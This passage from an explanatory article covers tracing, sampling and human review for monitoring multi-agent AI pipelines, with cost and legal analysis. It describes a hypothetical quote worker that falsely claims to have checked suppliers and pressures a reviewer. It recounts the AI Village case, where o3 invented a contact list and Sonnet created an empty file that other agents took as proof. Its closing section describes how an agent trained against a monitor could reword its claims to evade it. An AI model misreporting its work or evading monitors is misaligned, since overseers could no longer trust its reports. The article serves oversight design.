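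The field names are also still changing. OpenTelemetry has moved the conventions to their own repository, and TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI models, describes them as an emerging vocabulary. OpenTelemetry has already renamed the fields for token counts and removed an old field for prompts without a direct replacement. A monitor that looks for a field under its old name may find nothing and report no error. If it counts suspicious messages, the count will fall to zero. The operator can catch this by sending a planted order with a known false report through the system every day and checking that the count goes up by one.

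### Where the record stops

If the quote worker belongs to another company, the caller reaches it over a network, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has a separate type of span for that case. The caller can record its own request, the agent's answer and, if the agent's owner supplies it, the agent's version. But the calls to Northfield and Calder happen on the other company's machines, so the caller can't verify the claim to have checked three suppliers. For a remote agent, OpenTelemetry lists a field for the model requested but none for the model that responded, so the other company could replace the model without any change in the caller's trace.

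Reid and colleagues discuss this problem in an August 2026 report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Each organisation keeps its own logs, which aren't linked to the others' by default. The report, which lists controls without recommending policy, proposes shared identities for agents, a common log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and records that each participant signs. A signature would commit the quote worker's owner to the claim that the worker had contacted Imber, though it wouldn't prove the claim. That commitment would matter if Imber later denied receiving an enquiry.

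If the model's provider doesn't return the text of a worker's reasoning, the operator may have only the number of tokens the worker used for it. The operator might be able to tell from that number that the worker reasoned for longer than usual, but not what it reasoned about.

Agents may also share storage, like the file of supplier notes in the earlier example. A standard trace can hold the identifiers of the documents an agent retrieved, but the operator has to add who wrote them and on what evidence. Reid and colleagues describe a case, probably of confusion rather than manipulation, in which a file's origin mattered. It happened in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a chat. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When it asked Claude Sonnet to find the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name.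 Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them searched for it for four days, although people kept telling them that there was no list.

### How teams evaluate their agents today

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners, including 86 with agents in deployment, and interviewed 20 teams. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) cites its main findings, that 74 per cent depend primarily on human evaluation and that 68 per cent of agents take at most ten steps before a person has to intervene. The purchasing assistant makes seven model calls, so its runs are about as long as those of a typical production system. But human evaluation can't cover its traffic, because reading one day's orders at five minutes a run would take more than 8,000 hours.

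Smaller companies or newer products may do much less, though the evidence is thin. *AlphaEval* (2026) includes a survey of 27 companies with AI products, in which 70 per cent relied on developers to test as a side task, 26 per cent had no explicit evaluation criteria, and 63 per cent had little confidence that a model update improved their product. The 26 per cent is only seven companies, so the true share could be anywhere from 11 to 46 per cent even if the 27 were chosen at random. Still, a company that can't tell whether an update improved its product is unlikely to notice that the update made one worker slightly less honest.

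Buying a monitoring product doesn't guarantee that an operator will catch faults. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) reviews academic papers and "gray literature", including vendor material. Most of its sources on monitoring generative AI claim production use but report no evaluation. One vendor says more than 4,000 teams use its product, and another says it has monitored over 10 billion model outputs. These numbers measure sales or traffic and don't show how many faults the products missed.

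### Laws that require records and laws that limit them

The European Union's AI Act pushes operators towards keeping more. Its logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses whether people can repay a loan. An assistant that buys chairs would normally be exempt, but the same pipeline would be covered if it shortlisted applicants instead of suppliers. Three articles matter most here:

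- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it operates.
- Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to monitor it and to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise.
- Article 72 requires the system's provider to collect and analyse data on its performance after release. Where relevant, this includes how it interacts with other AI systems.

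These duties aren't in force yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The National Law Review gives both dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 12 doesn't specify which fields most high-risk systems must record, and it is debatable whether a trace without message text would be enough. Such a trace can reveal a crash or a timeout but not a false report. It's also unclear how much of a pipeline Article 72 covers. A quote worker from another company could plausibly count as another AI system, but an orchestrator and a worker built by the same company may count as parts of one system.

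Data-protection law, however, limits what operators can keep. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any trace that identifies a person, even if only by the office manager's name or email address. Operators can still log such traces, but they need a legal basis and a stated purpose, may keep only the data necessary for that purpose, and must delete it or make it anonymous when the purpose ends. The possibility of some future investigation is a weak justification for keeping every message for years. Replacing names with codes helps, although the data remains personal if somebody can reverse the codes.

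An operator might satisfy both sets of rules by keeping the default fields for six months and most message text for two weeks. It would keep the text longer for runs that a monitor flagged and for a random sample of the others, since an archive of only suspicious runs would be unrepresentative. Programs could read all the text, but people could open only the runs selected for review. Operators of high-risk systems might need to keep the text for the full six months. In either case, a lawyer would have to check the details.

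Some customers' contracts go further and forbid the operator to keep any of their messages. The operator can still compare the quote worker's report with its tool calls during the run, but can save only the result, such as "one contradicted claim". Nobody can later replay the decision or check whether the alert was right. The operator has to learn the monitor's error rates from planted orders, or from customers who agreed to storage and may differ from those who refused. If the model's provider has also promised to delete everything, there may be no copy of the messages left by the time somebody complains.

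### The price of reading every run

If the operator is allowed to keep the text, the next limit is money. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that logs contain information that outcomes cannot provide, and that analysing them costs far less than running more evaluations. The purchasing operator has already paid for the runs and only has to pay for reading the logs, but at its volume that is still a significant expense.

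Suppose a full trace contains 20,000 tokens and the monitor is a language model priced at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Reading one run costs 4 cents, so reading all 100,000 daily runs costs $4,000 a day, or about $1.5 million a year. If the monitor also writes 300 tokens on each run, that adds $300 a day, and 3,000 tokens of reasoning per run would add another $3,000 a day.

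Storage costs little by comparison. A 20,000-token trace is roughly 80 kilobytes of English text, so six months of traces would fill about 1.5 terabytes. At 2 cents per gigabyte a month, that costs around $30 a month, though a commercial monitoring service may charge much more.

Having the monitor read a random 5 per cent of runs cuts the cost to $200 a day, but it also cuts the number of manipulative runs the monitor reads by the same proportion. With ten manipulative runs a day, the sample will contain 0.5 on average, and on 60 per cent of days it will contain none. The cost per manipulative run read is $400, the same as when the monitor reads everything.

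### Two-stage sampling

The operator can do better by using inexpensive checks to choose which runs the language model monitor reads. Ordinary code first checks every run for signals such as a missing tool call or an unexpected contact. The monitor then reads every run the code flagged, plus a random sample of the rest.

The first stage works best when the agents' messages are easy for a program to read. Reid and colleagues recommend structured handoffs, in which agents fill in fixed fields instead of writing free text. The quote worker would complete one row for each supplier, stating whether it had asked for a quote and what reply it got. It could still enter a false "yes" for Imber, but a few lines of code would catch the contradiction. (A free-text box for remarks would let the pressure back in.)

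Suppose the code flags 2,000 runs a day, and these include six of the ten manipulative ones. The monitor reads them all, together with a random 3 per cent of the other 98,000:

| Plan | Runs the monitor reads each day | Input cost | Manipulative runs among them, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run | 100,000 | $4,000 | 10 |
| Random 5 per cent | 5,000 | $200 | 0.5 |
| Flagged runs and 3 per cent of the rest | 4,940 | $198 | 6.1 |

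For the same money as the simple random sample, the monitor reviews twelve times as many manipulative runs. This gain depends entirely on the code catching six of the ten. If the worker manipulates in a way that doesn't affect the cheap signals, the monitor reviews manipulative runs only from the random share, and slightly fewer of them than with the simple sample.

The random share also makes it possible to estimate how common manipulation is. Dividing 6.1 by 4,940 would give a rate of 0.12 per cent, twelve times too high, because the operator deliberately chose suspicious runs. The correction is to count each manipulative run 1/*q* times, where *q* was its chance of selection. A flagged run had a chance of 1 and counts once. A run from the random share had a chance of 0.03 and counts 33.3 times. The expected total is

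6 × 1 + 4 × 0.03 × 33.3 = 10,

which is the true number. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It is unbiased whatever the cheap signals miss, as long as every run had some chance of selection and the monitor's verdicts are correct.

The estimate is unbiased but imprecise. On 89 per cent of days the random share will contain no manipulative run and the estimate will be 6. On most other days it will be 39. Averaged over 30 days, the standard error is about 2.1 runs a day, compared with 2.5 for a simple 5 per cent sample. Two-stage sampling is far better at finding cases but only a little better at estimating how many there are.

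The code can select runs only after they have ended. The fields that OpenTelemetry specifies should be available for sampling decisions at the start of a model call, such as the operation and the model's name, can't reveal a false report. If the tracing software can upload message text to separate storage, OpenTelemetry recommends doing so whether or not the span is kept. The text can then stay there until the code has finished. The operator also has to store each run's probability of selection, for which there is no standard field.

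The chance of review can vary with the stakes. An operator might read every order above £50,000 and 1 per cent of those below £100, and the same weighting would keep the estimate correct.

### People as the last stage

The monitor makes mistakes, so people have to check some of its work. With the error rates from the first purchasing example, it would raise about 55 alerts a day on the 4,940 runs it reads, and five or six of them would be real. Suppose people read all 55, plus a random 1 per cent of the runs the monitor cleared, which is another 49. At five minutes each, that takes almost nine hours. If reviewers cost $40 an hour, the day's review costs about $350, which is more than it costs to have the monitor read the runs.

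The weights multiply across stages. If the monitor cleared a run from the random share, that run had a 0.03 × 0.01 chance of reaching a person, so it counts 3,333 times if it turns out to be manipulative. At these rates, people would find such a run about once every 23 years, and the estimate for that day would be absurdly high. It makes more sense to leave the cleared runs out of the daily estimate, which lowers it from 10 to 9 on average, and to use planted cases to measure what the monitor misses. The 49 cleared runs are still worth reading because any common behavior that the monitor overlooks would soon turn up among them.

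These figures also depend on reviewers paying attention, which is difficult when nine alerts out of ten are false. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking how long alerts wait, how long reviewers spend on each and how often they overrule the system. If the load exceeds the limit, the operator should slow the pipeline down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. The report also suggests planting known faults in the queue to see whether reviewers catch them.

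A second test is to give reviewers a finished run and ask them to explain what happened, why, and where somebody could have stepped in. This can be hard in a pipeline because a decision may be spread across several agents, even when each agent's log is readable.

### What an alert can lead to

To protect one order, nobody has to decide whether the quote worker manipulated anyone. Its report contradicts its tool calls, and that is reason enough to hold the order and ask for the quotes again. The harder question, whether the worker has a habit of doing this, needs many runs and affects the whole service. The two decisions should therefore belong to different people:

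| Finding | Possible response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| One report contradicts its tool records | Hold the order and repeat the quote step | Software, under a rule that the operator has approved |
| A message may have pressed the reviewer into approval | Replay the decision and read more of that worker's runs | A human reviewer |
| A worker's false claims have become more common since an update | Restore the previous version, or switch to manual work | The person responsible for that worker |
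| Customers have received wrong orders | Tell them and offer a remedy | A senior manager, with legal advice |

This roughly follows the triage that Reid and colleagues propose, in which automatic rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and people handle the rest. They also call for a named owner for every agent, and for reviewers with the authority to stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools or reverse its pending actions. A reviewer who can only approve or comment can't stop an agent from placing more orders. If the owner's targets depend on the worker's acceptance rate, someone else should make the final decision.

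Timing limits all of these responses. Once the office manager has confirmed the order and Northfield has accepted it, the operator can't cancel it alone. An alert the next morning can still help the operator improve the worker, but it helps with that order only if the contract allows a cancellation period. So it makes sense to run the quick checks before the confirmation button appears and leave the slower reading for afterwards.

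The AI Act will make some of these choices mandatory for high-risk systems. Under Article 26, an organisation must suspend its use of a system and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that use presents a serious enough risk to people's health, safety or rights. It must also assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it.

Reid and colleagues advise against using a monitor's scores as a reward, because the agents may learn to evade the monitor. If the quote worker were trained until the alerts stopped, it could replace "I checked all three suppliers" with "Northfield is the best available option", which leads the orchestrator to the same decision but gives the code no claim to compare with the tool records.
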